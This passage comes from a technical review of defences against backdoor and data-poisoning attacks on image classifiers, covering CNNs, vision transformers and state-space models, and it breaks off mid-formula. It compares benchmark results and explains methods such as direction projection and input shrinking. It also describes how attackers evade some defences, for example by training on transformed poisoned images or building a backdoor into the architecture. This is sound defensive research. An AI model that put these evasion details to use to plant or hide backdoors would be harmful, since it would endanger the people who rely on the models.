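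The ViT may also have been trained differently from the CNNs. Without an attack, it scored 91% on CIFAR-100, against 72–79% for the CNNs. A ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-100's 50,000 small images would not normally get near 91%, so this one was probably pretrained on a larger dataset. If the CNNs were not, the comparison mixes the effects of architecture and pretraining.

On MNIST, many defences that left the CNNs accurate also reduced the ViT's accuracy considerably. PDB and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) were fairly consistent across the three CNNs on both small datasets. NAD had the best overall results on CIFAR-100, where it kept the CNNs' accuracy between the mid-60s and the mid-70s, but its ASR was still about 25%, so it had not fully removed the backdoor.

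### Results by trigger

On MNIST, the type of trigger made little difference. PDB and NAD held the ASR to roughly 10–18% against patch, blended-image and warping triggers, and kept CA between 92% and 99%.

The trigger mattered much more on CIFAR-100. PDB and NAD reduced the ASR to 1% or less against the simpler triggers, with a CA of 60–70%. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) had tested PDB against seven attacks, so its good results on familiar triggers are unsurprising. But PDB's average ASR on CIFAR-100 was 22% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Narcissus can't explain that average, because a clean-label attack can poison only target-class images, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. At least one of the four dirty-label attacks must therefore have had an ASR far above 1%.

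A defence can fail against an attack that looks easy to stop. Incompatibility clustering, which sorts the training data into groups that do not help each other's accuracy, left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. A designer who tests only against sophisticated attacks would miss this failure.

Narcissus was the hardest attack to defend against. Without a defence, its attack success rate averaged 69% across the four models. Trap and Replace reduced this to about 22%, with a clean accuracy of about 53%, which Abad and colleagues call somewhat usable. Meta-Sift and AIBD reduced the success rate further, but their clean accuracy fell below 10%. Methods that filter out unusual examples, such as Spectral Signatures, often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working.

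The conditions were unusually harsh, however. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Narcissus poisoned every image in the target class, leaving defences no clean images of that class for comparison. Zeng and colleagues used the same overall rate on CIFAR-10, where it poisons only a tenth of the target class, and Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. Narcissus was also the only clean-label attack in the comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of correct labels from that of its particular trigger.

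### Results by poisoning rate

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences become less robust as the poisoning rate rises. Their CIFAR-100 results clearly support this for some defences. With Spectral Signatures, the ASR rose from 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%. With BadExpert, which screens inputs using a second model that isolates the backdoor, it rose from 67% to 99%.

Other defences did better at higher poisoning rates. PDB left an ASR of 34–37% at the two lowest rates and 21–22% at the two highest. Trap and Replace improved from 27% to about 18%, and NAD from 32–33% to 21–25%. Part of the reason must be that only the low-rate averages include Narcissus. The averages therefore differ in their mix of attacks as well as in the amount of poison, and they don't support a general rule about either.

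The runs at a rate of zero are easier to interpret. They measure what a defence costs someone whose data was clean all along, a question that most of the 183 papers leave out. On CIFAR-100, the four models averaged 80% without an attack or a defence. With a defence, the averages were:

- PDB: 72%
- NAD: 68%
- Trap and Replace: 55%
- I-BAU, which searches for input changes that mislead the model and trains it to ignore them: 40%
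- Meta-Sift: 13%

A defender who only suspects poisoning would have to weigh the 25-point loss from Trap and Replace against a backdoor that may not exist.

### ImageNet-1K and the case of Meta-Sift

Changing the dataset had the largest effect. The table gives average results at a poisoning rate of 1%, except in the row without a defence, which averages results across all poisoning rates above zero and the attacks that worked.

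| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: CA | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| PDB | 37% | 65% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 33% | 65% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18% | 55% | 3% | 15% |
| I-BAU | 25% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 64% | 58% | 85% | 16% |
| BadExpert | 74% | 82% | 57% | 77% |
| Meta-Sift | 23% | 12% | 0.2% | 71% |

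NAD's average ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K has little to do with the backdoor, as it was also 50% when there was no attack. NAD's clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model scores on 1,000 equally common classes if it gives every image the same label. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. NAD's averages at the various poisoning rates were 50% or 42.9% (three in seven), as one would expect if every run had an ASR of either 100% or zero.

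Meta-Sift was the only defence in the comparison to combine a near-zero ASR with a usable CA (roughly 66–80%) on ImageNet-1K. It did so on all four architectures and against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. All three attacks worked well without a defence, so Meta-Sift did lower the ASR. But on CIFAR-100 its CA was about 12%, and its ASR rose from 8% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68% at the highest.

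The CIFAR-100 result is to be expected, because Meta-Sift only selects a small clean subset. Zeng and colleagues mostly had it select 1,000 images, which is 100 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 10 per class on CIFAR-100. A network trained from scratch on 10 images per class would do about as badly. The rising ASR is also to be expected, because Meta-Sift needs most of the target class to be clean, which is no longer true at poisoning rates of about 1% or more.

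Meta-Sift's CA on ImageNet-1K matches the undefended average almost exactly, although by the same reasoning the defence should have failed there. Each class has about 1,280 images, and a dirty-label attacker with a poisoning rate of 0.5% adds about 6,400 relabelled images to the target class. The poison therefore outnumbers the clean images in that class by five to one even at the lowest rate. A subset of 1,000 images would contain one image per class, and nobody can train a model to 71% accuracy on that.

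A likely explanation is that the ImageNet models started from weights that already recognised the 1,000 classes. Such a model's predictions conflict with a wrong label, however many photographs carry it, and a little further training on a few clean images would not damage its accuracy. The earlier training would then explain much of the result. This is an inference from the numbers, but it is easy to test by running Meta-Sift on ImageNet-1K again from random starting weights. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that Meta-Sift scales to large datasets. Zeng and colleagues found that applying it to ImageNet directly took too much computation, so they split the dataset into smaller subsets.

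### Repeated runs and the test of detectors

Abad and colleagues tested each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, to see how much results vary by chance. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half.

This weakens the main comparison, where most results probably come from a single run. The comparison covers 13 defences, three datasets, four architectures and 23 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. That makes 3,588 possible conditions, more than the total number of successful runs. Results for the undefended models also show signs of noise. On ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18 scored 58% without an attack and 64–65% with one, although poisoning should not make a model more accurate. A four-point gap between PDB and NAD is therefore no reason to prefer either.

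The remaining three defences are detectors, which check whether a trained model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, Unicorn (a later trigger-inversion method) and BAN (which disturbs a model's neurons to find backdoors) on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors detected BadNets and AdvDoor on different architectures wherever those attacks worked, but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other models.

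Ten models are too few for precise estimates. A detector that catches nine of them could have a true detection rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Since all ten were poisoned, a detector that flagged every model would score perfectly. False alarms are a concern on CIFAR-100, where Neural Cleanse's usual threshold would flag about two of the 100 classes by chance.

### Which conclusions hold up

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only image models and only five attacks, none designed with a particular defence in mind. They also left every defence at its default settings, which they say probably made several look worse than they are. They give the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others; their list has 16.

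The averages are also hard to compare, because some runs failed or timed out and two averages in the same table may therefore cover different models and attacks. BadExpert's average CA on CIFAR-100 is 82%, higher than the 75% of the undefended models. BadExpert screens inputs, which does not make a model better at recognising them, so the two averages must cover different runs or different images.

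The finding that success on one dataset does not predict success on another still holds. The gaps are far too large to be noise, and Wang and colleagues independently found another when they tested Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) against the same faint, image-wide trigger on two datasets, using the same network. ABL left an ASR of 7% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on German road signs. They also could not get reasonable results from I-BAU on a 12-class subset of ImageNet even after careful tuning, so default settings are not always to blame. However, NAD and ABL kept a CA of about 71% on that subset, compared with 74.5% for an undefended model. Large photographs alone therefore don't explain why both defences collapsed on ImageNet-1K. A more plausible cause is the increase from 12 classes to 1,000, or settings that nobody had adjusted for that increase.

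It is also safe to conclude that none of the 13 defences, run as supplied, combined a low ASR with a usable CA on all three datasets. This result is relevant to anyone who downloads a defence and runs it unchanged. A skilled user might still find settings that make some of the underlying methods work.

The evidence on triggers is good for the three dirty-label attacks that worked on every dataset, but limited for clean-label poisoning, which was tested with only one attack on one dataset. The conclusion about architecture is the least certain, because ViT-B/16 was the only transformer in the comparison and its poor results could come from its attention layers, its pretraining or settings chosen for CNNs.

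## Moving a defence from convolutional networks to transformers

Abad and colleagues tested only one transformer, but other results also suggest that defences weaken on ViTs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites the public results of BackdoorBench, where defences that work well on CNNs do much worse on ViTs. Some defences need components that a ViT does not have, and others search for backdoor neurons, although a ViT need not store a backdoor in particular neurons. Part of the gap may also come from how researchers train the two kinds of model.

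### Components that a ViT lacks

Several pruning methods cannot run on a standard ViT without modification. Wu and colleagues note that Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and two related methods, EP and BNP, need information from batch-normalisation layers, which a standard ViT lacks.

ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, also uses layer normalisation, so these methods cannot run on it unchanged either. The problem is therefore not caused by attention. ANP in its original form perturbs the weights and biases of individual neurons, so it could still be applied to the MLPs of a ViT. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in all. But that is almost eight times as many masks as a ResNet-18 needs, and the defender would have to learn them from the same few hundred clean images. Masking MLP neurons would also leave the attention layers unchanged.

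Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) is hard to move to transformers for a different reason. It computes an upper bound on each channel's sensitivity from the fixed weights of that channel's filter. An attention layer mixes tokens in proportions that depend on the input, so its weight matrices don't give a comparable bound for each channel. Karayalçin and colleagues say that schemes of this kind are tailored to CNNs and don't translate directly.

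Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) could run on a ViT with some adaptation, because the 196 patch tokens form a 14 by 14 grid from which it can compute attention maps. However, many ViTs classify the image using an extra classification token, which is not part of the grid. If the backdoor acts mainly through that token, the attention maps may barely show it.

Neural Cleanse, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and Spectral Signatures don't depend on any particular network component, so all three run on a ViT. If they do worse there, the reason must be their settings or their assumptions about how a model learns.

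### Why deleting neurons may not be enough

Pruning assumes that a backdoor occupies particular neurons or channels. This assumption has some support in CNNs, which apply their non-linear function to each channel separately, because this encourages each feature to stay in its own channel. There is less reason to expect this in a transformer's residual stream. Layers read and write the stream linearly, so a feature can be any direction in it, including one spread across every coordinate. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore consider it less principled to search a transformer for a set of backdoor neurons, as several trigger-inversion methods do.

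An extreme case shows how this affects pruning. ViT-B/16 represents each token as 768 numbers. Suppose the trigger adds a vector of length 1 to the stream, spread evenly over all 768 coordinates. Each coordinate of the vector is then 1/√768, or about 0.036, and contributes 1/768 of the squared length. Deleting one coordinate removes about 0.13% of the trigger's signal, measured by squared length. Deleting 77 removes about 10%, along with about 10% of every other feature spread out in the same way.

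The alternative is to remove the direction itself. If r̂ is the trigger's direction, scaled to length 1, and v is the content of the stream, the defender replaces v by

v − (r̂ · v) r̂

In two dimensions, take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (3, 1). The dot product r̂ · v is 2.6, so the defender subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from v and is left with (1.44, −1.08). This vector's dot product with r̂ is zero, so none of the trigger's signal remains. In 768 dimensions, the subtraction still removes all of the signal, and an unrelated feature pointing in a random direction loses only about 0.13% of its squared length on average.

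Real backdoors probably fall between the two extremes. A ViT's MLPs apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so some neurons may well specialise in a trigger. The example explains why pruning can fail on a transformer, but it doesn't prove that it always will.

### Blocking, dropping and shuffling patches

In 2022 two groups designed defences around ways that ViTs behave differently from CNNs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used heatmaps that show which parts of an image led a model to its answer. When a triggered image fooled a ViT, the heatmap clearly highlighted the trigger, whereas on CNNs the brightest region usually missed it. Their defence computes the heatmap for the predicted class, blacks out a square of the image at the heatmap's brightest point and classifies the image again.

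They tested it against a clean-label attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker makes an image that looks like an ordinary member of the target class but whose features match those of a triggered image from another class. With 600 such images, 0.05% of ImageNet, the attack reached an ASR of 61.4% on ViT-Base. Blocking reduced this to 16.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On CaiT, another transformer, the ASR fell from 83.9% to 31.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points. On a ResNet-50, the ASR rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten points.

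The defence suits patch triggers, which a black square can cover, but not triggers that spread over the whole image, such as a warp or a faint overlaid picture. Even for patches, Subramanya and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size, and in their main experiments the square was exactly as large as the trigger.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the difference to architecture alone. The researchers used one method to draw heatmaps for ViTs and others for CNNs, so the CNN heatmaps may have been worse at finding triggers. They also trained only the final layer of each model and froze the rest. The backdoor was therefore a new use of existing features, and the result may not extend to a model whose earlier layers have learned to recognise the trigger.

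Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, screen inputs by damaging them. PatchDrop removes random pieces of an image, and PatchShuffle rearranges them. The procedure is:

1. Take a small set of clean images, drop random pieces of each one many times, and count how often the model's answer changes. Do the same with shuffling.
2. Set a drop threshold that about 90% of the clean images stay below, and a shuffle threshold that about 90% stay above.
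3. Repeat the process on each new image. Flag it if its answer changes unusually often under dropping or unusually rarely under shuffling.

Dropping works against patch triggers because a ViT can often recognise an object with much of the image missing, but the backdoor needs the patch. If the trigger lies in one cell of an 8 by 8 grid and the defender drops six cells in each of 20 trials, the trigger disappears at least once for 86% of triggered images. Shuffling is for triggers that cover the whole image. It breaks up the object, so the model's prediction for a clean image usually changes, but every piece still carries some of the trigger, so the model still assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class.

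The table shows how well the combination worked on a ViT and a ResNet-18. The ReFool attack blends a reflection into the image.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT: detected | ViT: false alarms | ResNet-18: detected | ResNet-18: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets), CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.5% | 89% | 11% |
| Patch, German road signs | 95% | 1% | 94% | 10% |
| Patch, TinyImageNet | 96% | 35% | 99% | 44% |
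| Reflection (ReFool), CIFAR-10 | 90% | 17% | 49% | 11% |
| Reflection, German road signs | 84% | 4% | 80% | 3% |
| Reflection, TinyImageNet | 91% | 12% | 12% | 4% |

Against patches, the defence detected about as many triggered images on the ResNet as on the ViT, so the ViT's advantage was mostly in fewer false alarms. Doan and colleagues put the ViT's false alarm rate below 3%, which is true of the two easier datasets but not of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A system that rejected a third of its legitimate inputs would be unusable for most purposes.

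Karayalçin and colleagues say that both 2022 defences look for anomalies in attention and work well only against patch triggers. That is a fair description of the blocking defence. But the method of Doan and colleagues counts changes in the model's answers, not anomalies in attention, and it detected 84–91% of the images with a reflection. It may still miss other distributed triggers, because shuffling depends on the model recognising the trigger from pieces in the wrong places. This is plausible for an even texture but less so for a picture whose parts all look different.

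### A single direction for the backdoor

Karayalçin and colleagues asked how a ViT represents a trigger when the researcher already knows what the trigger is. They took a set of clean images x and made a triggered copy x_t of each. At every layer l they recorded the model's activations for both versions and averaged the difference:

rˡ = average over all pairs of (x_tˡ − xˡ)

Averaging tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to one photograph and leaves what the trigger adds to all of them. The researchers computed one version of this direction from the classification token alone and another from all the tokens together.

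A direction found in this way could be a by-product of the backdoor with no influence on the output, so they tested whether changing the activations along it affected the output. Adding the all-token direction to the activations of clean images made the model assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct answer for 53.8%. The direction for the classification token alone had a weaker effect, with 67.6% and 21.3% respectively.

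They then removed the direction permanently by editing the weights. To choose one layer's direction for this, they took the layer where the two effects of steering together increased most over the layer before. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, namely the initial embedding and the output projections of the attention layers and MLPs, they computed

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

This is the projection from the two-dimensional example, applied in advance. Whatever the input, the edited matrix writes nothing along r̂.

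The backdoored models came from BackdoorBench's public collection and were all ViT-B/16, with seven kinds of attack and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The main averages cover the 33 models, out of 48, whose ASR was at least 90% before the edit:

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered images classified correctly after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
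| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The edit reduced the ASR of every attack to below 5% except Blended on CIFAR-100, whose ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Blended lays a fixed picture over the image, and Karayalçin and colleagues found that the model has to detect different parts of that picture in different tokens. A single direction may not capture all of these parts, although this does not explain why the edit worked against Blended on CIFAR-10.

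Overall clean accuracy can barely change even when the target class loses much of its accuracy. The detailed results for CIFAR-100 include the model's accuracy on clean images of one class, evidently the attacker's target. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this accuracy fell from 73% to 38% for BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, which uses a patch. The average hardly reflects these losses because one class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set. The target class probably loses accuracy because the trigger's direction overlaps with the direction that the classifier uses to identify that class. In the TrojanNN case, an ASR of zero is weak evidence that the defence worked, because the model no longer predicts the target class for any image. Its 55.7% accuracy on triggered images is better evidence.

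Karayalçin and colleagues make clear that nobody can use this procedure as a defence without the trigger. It still shows that a compact repair exists for most of these ViTs. A defender who reconstructed a good enough imitation of the trigger could in principle apply the same edit, so the unsolved part is finding the direction.

The direction also showed how different triggers travel through the network. With a patch or a blended picture, adding the all-token direction works best in the earliest layers, before the model has combined the parts of the trigger. Faint distributed and sample-specific triggers reach the classification token earlier than fixed, visible ones. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that each token can detect a slight warp or colour change by itself, whereas the model has to recognise a fixed pattern by position. They saw similar behaviour in two other transformers, DeiT-S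 and Swin-S, with one patch attack and one warping attack.

One check by Karayalçin and colleagues suggests that an effect of the number of classes can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Earlier studies of backdoored CNNs had found that small, deliberately misleading changes to clean images tend to push them into the attacker's target class, and some defences rely on this tendency. In ViTs trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, such changes sent 41% of images to the target class under BPP, but only about 8% under BadNets and 0.2% under Blended. The results on CIFAR-10 were closer to the earlier ones. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the tendency is largely confined to datasets with few classes, so a defence that relies on it might also fail on a CNN with 100 classes.

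### A test that reads only the weights

Because faint triggers appear in the early layers, Karayalçin and colleagues developed a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The final layer of a ViT has one row of weights cᵢ for each class, and this row gives the direction in the residual stream that counts as evidence for that class. Recognising an object normally takes many layers, so the first few are unlikely to write directly along any of these rows. A backdoor is a shortcut, so it may cause them to do so.

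For each class, the test multiplies cᵢ by the output weights of the first n layers and counts the results whose size exceeds a threshold t. It then compares the highest count with the second highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of all counts except the highest, t)

A model with Z above 3 is suspect, and the top class is the presumed target. For example, if the highest count is 40, the next highest is 4 and the standard deviation of the rest is 2, Z is 18.

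The test takes about a minute per model. It readily detected BPP and the image-warping attack WaNet, and it identified the right class across many combinations of n and t. SSBA, a sample-specific attack, was often a borderline case. The test did not work at all against patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Its strengths are almost the reverse of the blocking defence's, so someone with a downloaded ViT could reasonably use both.

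Such a defender would still have to choose n and t. Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one will reveal a borderline backdoor, but also that a clean model will exceed 3 for at least one of them, so the defender would need to run the same search on ViTs known to be clean. The formula is also weaker if the attacker plants two backdoors with different targets, because both target classes could then have high counts, which would shrink the gap between the highest and second-highest. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily.

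### Architecture or pretraining?

Pretraining, which may have skewed the comparison by Abad and colleagues, is common practice for ViTs. A large ViT overfits when trained from scratch on a small dataset, so researchers usually start with weights pretrained on a large clean dataset and fine-tune them on the poisoned one. They often train CNNs from random weights instead.

BackdoorBench probably mixes the two in this way. Without an attack, its ViT-B/16 scores 77% on Tiny ImageNet, which would be very hard to reach without pretraining, and its version of ResNet-18 scores 58%. Doan and colleagues, who pretrained all their models, got 69% from a ResNet-18 on the same dataset even with a backdoor in it. Image size and other details may explain some of the 11-point gap between the ResNets, but most likely BackdoorBench trained its ResNet from scratch.

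Pretraining can change the features available to a defence even when the architecture stays the same. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares two copies of a CNN, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poisoning. The poisoned images form a fairly isolated group in the feature space of the copy that started from ImageNet weights, but are mixed with the clean images in the copy that started from random weights. The evidence is a pair of two-dimensional plots for one attack, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

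Pretraining should bias the comparison in different directions for different defences. Spectral Signatures needs poisoned examples to be distinguishable from clean ones, so pretraining ought to help it. If it still does worse on a fine-tuned ViT than on a CNN trained from scratch, the architecture may hurt the defence more than the results show. ABL needs the loss to fall faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. A pretrained model also learns to classify the clean images quickly, which narrows that gap, so ABL could fail on a ViT because of pretraining rather than attention.

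Doan and colleagues avoid much of this confusion because all their CNNs were pretrained too. One was BiT, from a family of CNNs designed for large-scale pretraining. On TinyImageNet, the patch-processing defence detected 91% of images with a reflection on the ViT but only 5% on BiT. Pretraining alone was therefore not enough to make the defence work, and architecture is a more convincing explanation here than in most comparisons.

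The results of Karayalçin and colleagues are less certain to hold for transformers trained from scratch. They fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S from pretrained weights, and very probably did the same for the 33 main models. Fine-tuning on poisoned data may add little more than one new direction to a finished model. A backdoor that a ViT learned while training from scratch might be less compact and harder to project out.

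When a defence is tested on a new architecture, the training method may also change, so the results don't isolate the effect of the architecture. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* adds a small side branch to absorb the backdoor during training and discards it afterwards. For a CNN, the branch has one convolutional block for each step at which the main network halves the size of its maps. For a ViT, it is a transformer with half as many blocks as the original, though a quarter or three quarters as many also work. On ImageNet-1K, with a poisoning rate of 10%, this reduced the ASR of BadNets on ViT-B/16 from 97.3% to 0.1% without reducing clean accuracy. The idea evidently does not depend on convolution, but these ViT results come from fine-tuning under a patch attack, whereas the main CNN results come from training from scratch, which the researchers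 describe as the harder case.

To separate the two effects, someone would have to test each defence in all four combinations of architecture and starting point. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on a CNN trained from scratch and 50% on a fine-tuned ViT:

| | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from clean weights |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5% | ? |
| ViT | ? | 50% |

If the fine-tuned CNN also comes out near 50% and the ViT trained from scratch near 5%, the cause is the training. If the fine-tuned CNN comes out near 5% and the ViT trained from scratch near 50%, the cause is the architecture. Any other pattern would mean that both matter or that the effect of one depends on the other.

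ImageNet-1K would be suitable because it is large enough to train a ViT such as DeiT from scratch. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are similar in size, and adding a ConvNeXt would help to separate the effect of layer normalisation from that of attention. Every cell should use the same poisoned images and get the same effort in choosing settings, and the attack should succeed about equally often in each before the defence runs. With three types of trigger and five repetitions, the four main cells require 60 backdoored models. Starting with only the fine-tuned CNN cell would take much less compute. This would involve fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet on poisoned CIFAR-100 and running the defences that have already failed on ViTs.

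### State-space models

Transformers are unlikely to be the last new architecture that defences have to be adapted to. A state-space model also cuts an image into patches, but it processes them in sequence and updates a running summary, the hidden state, instead of comparing every patch with every other. VMamba, one of the first such models for images, scans the patches in four directions. These models have no attention weights, so a defender could not draw the heatmaps that Subramanya and colleagues used for ViTs and would need another way to locate a trigger.

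Early work on backdoors in state-space models is mainly about attacks. *BadVim* (2024) reports that the state-space mechanism makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors. Wu and Zhang's *BadViM* (2025) attacks Vision Mamba, one such model, by pulling the hidden states of triggered images towards those of the target class. The backdoor withstood PatchDrop, PatchShuffle and JPEG compression. However, the attack was designed specifically for this architecture, so PatchDrop and PatchShuffle might still stop an ordinary BadNets backdoor in the same model.

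*BadScan* (2024) describes a backdoor in VMamba that is built into the design of the network and works whatever the weights are. Pruning, fine-tuning and projecting a direction out of the weights are all designed for backdoors that the model has learned. A user who downloaded this design and trained it from scratch on clean data would still have the backdoor, and would have to inspect the code that defines the network to find it.

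## Defending a model without reading its internals

Defenders could avoid adapting their methods to every new architecture by building defences that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Such a defence will run on a CNN, a ViT or a state-space model without modification, but it may not work equally well on all of them. For example, the patch-processing defence of Doan and colleagues uses only a model's answers, yet it was often much worse at detecting reflections on CNNs than on a ViT.

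### Moving the trigger

One of the simplest defences is to alter every input before the model classifies it. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a backdoor using a 3 by 3 pixel square in a fixed position on CIFAR-10 images, then moved the square at test time. Moving it two or three pixels cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%.

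A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move everything in the image. Li and colleagues tested two ways to do this, Flip and ShrinkPad. Flip mirrors the image from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels and restores the original size with black borders of random width. On VGG-19, shrinking by four pixels reduced the ASR of a patch trigger from 100% to 1.6%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. Flip reduced the ASR to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But Flip had no effect on a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger, which looks the same when mirrored.

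The same paper explains that an attacker can get round both defences by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images before training. The model then learns to respond to the trigger in many positions. Three attacks modified in this way had an ASR of 91–100% under four-pixel shrinking.

Many attackers may get this benefit without trying. Li and colleagues added the trigger after randomly cropping the training images as usual, so it was always in the same place. Someone who trains on a poisoned dataset normally crops images that already contain the trigger, which should make the backdoor less sensitive to the trigger's position. Their results therefore probably overstate how fragile triggers are in practice.

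The defence is also poorly suited to physical triggers. Li and colleagues printed triggered images and photographed them from different distances. The ordinary backdoor failed, but the one trained on transformed images worked. A sticker on a real road sign has to work from many distances and angles, so an attacker using a physical trigger has to make it robust anyway.

### Shrinking and rebuilding the image

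Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, combine shrinking with a repair step, for a defender who can see only the model's output labels. They chose shrinking after testing ten transformations, each paired with an approximate inverse, against five attacks. The defence works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the image's label.
2. Shrink the image by a random factor and enlarge it again with a super-resolution network, a ready-made model that fills in plausible detail. Ask for the label again, and if it has changed, use the new one.
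3. If it has not changed, divide the image's spatial frequencies into bands, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Remove one band at a time and ask for the label each time. If removing a band changes the label, use that version, preferring the highest band if several do so.
4. If the label never changes, treat the image as clean and keep the original answer.

The super-resolution network has no reason to restore a trigger it never learned. The table shows averages over ten attacks.

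| Dataset | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 99.9% | 7.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 93.7% | 73.4% | 99.9% | 11.3% |
| German road signs | 93.3% | 82.6% | 87.6% | 20.0% |

Lite-BD replaces an answer only when the label changes, so all of the lost accuracy comes from clean images whose label changed. On Fashion-MNIST, the label must have changed for at least a fifth of clean images. Each extra transformation may catch a trigger, but it may also spoil a correct answer.

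The averages also obscure a failure against the simplest attack, the BadNets patch, which still had an ASR of 54.4% on road signs, compared with 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Miah and Bi used a VGG-11 for the road signs and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, so either the dataset or the architecture could explain the difference.

The two stages work against different triggers. Shrinking and enlarging alone left an ASR of about 95% for SIG, which overlays regular stripes, and for an attack that uses a smooth low-frequency pattern. Frequency filtering alone left an ASR of 98% for BadNets. Combining the stages made all three rates much lower, but the ASR for SIG was still 22.6%, compared with 3.2% for filtering alone. A defender who did not know the trigger was SIG could not have known that filtering alone would work better.

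Miah and Bi also tested ShrinkPad and got much worse results than Li and colleagues, who designed it. Its average CA on CIFAR-10 was 69.6% and its average ASR 39.0%, and on road signs its CA was only 8.2%. Miah and Bi used a larger patch, 6 by 6 pixels, so a small shift leaves more of it in place. The loss of accuracy may come from a difference in training, since Li and colleagues trained their models on randomly cropped images with padding, which would have accustomed them to black borders. If so, ShrinkPad depends on how the model was trained, even though it never reads the model's weights.

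Miah and Bi tested Lite-BD against five attacks on three more architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10. The highest ASR after the defence was 8.6% on DenseNet-121, 12.8% on MobileNetV1 and 20.3% on a ViT. For BadNets, the ASR was below 1% on both CNNs and 17.5% on the ViT. They conclude that the defence is model-agnostic, which is true in that it runs on all three models and weakens every attack. But the ViT's clean accuracy was only 66–74% before the defence, whereas the fine-tuned ViTs that Karayalçin and colleagues studied averaged about 95% on the same dataset. Miah and Bi probably trained theirs from scratch, so the result may not apply to the pretrained ViTs that most people use. They also don't report clean accuracy after the defence for these three models, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

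Lite-BD takes about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 and 6.2 seconds for two rival defences that repair images with diffusion models. Both rivals failed almost completely against the 6 by 6 patch, perhaps because the diffusion models rebuilt it. Miah and Bi report no test against an attacker who adds shrunken and enlarged copies of the poisoned images to the training set, the obvious way to adapt Li and colleagues' trick.

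### Checking answers against a second model

Another approach leaves the image alone and asks a different model about it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, describe PRISM, which compares each answer with the judgement of a vision-language model. Their main choice is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". PRISM needs only the suspect classifier's label for each image:

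1. Send the image to the classifier and to CLIP.
2. Score every class by averaging two similarities: between the image and the class name, and between the image and a prototype, which is the running average of earlier images that PRISM accepted as members of that class.
3. Compute the margin Δ = exp(score of the classifier's class − highest score of any other class).
4. Accept the classifier's answer if Δ is above a threshold for that class, and use the image to update the prototype and the threshold.
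5. Otherwise, output the class with the highest score in step 2.

The threshold for each class is

τ = μ + (ζ + γ(ζ² − 1)/6) · σ

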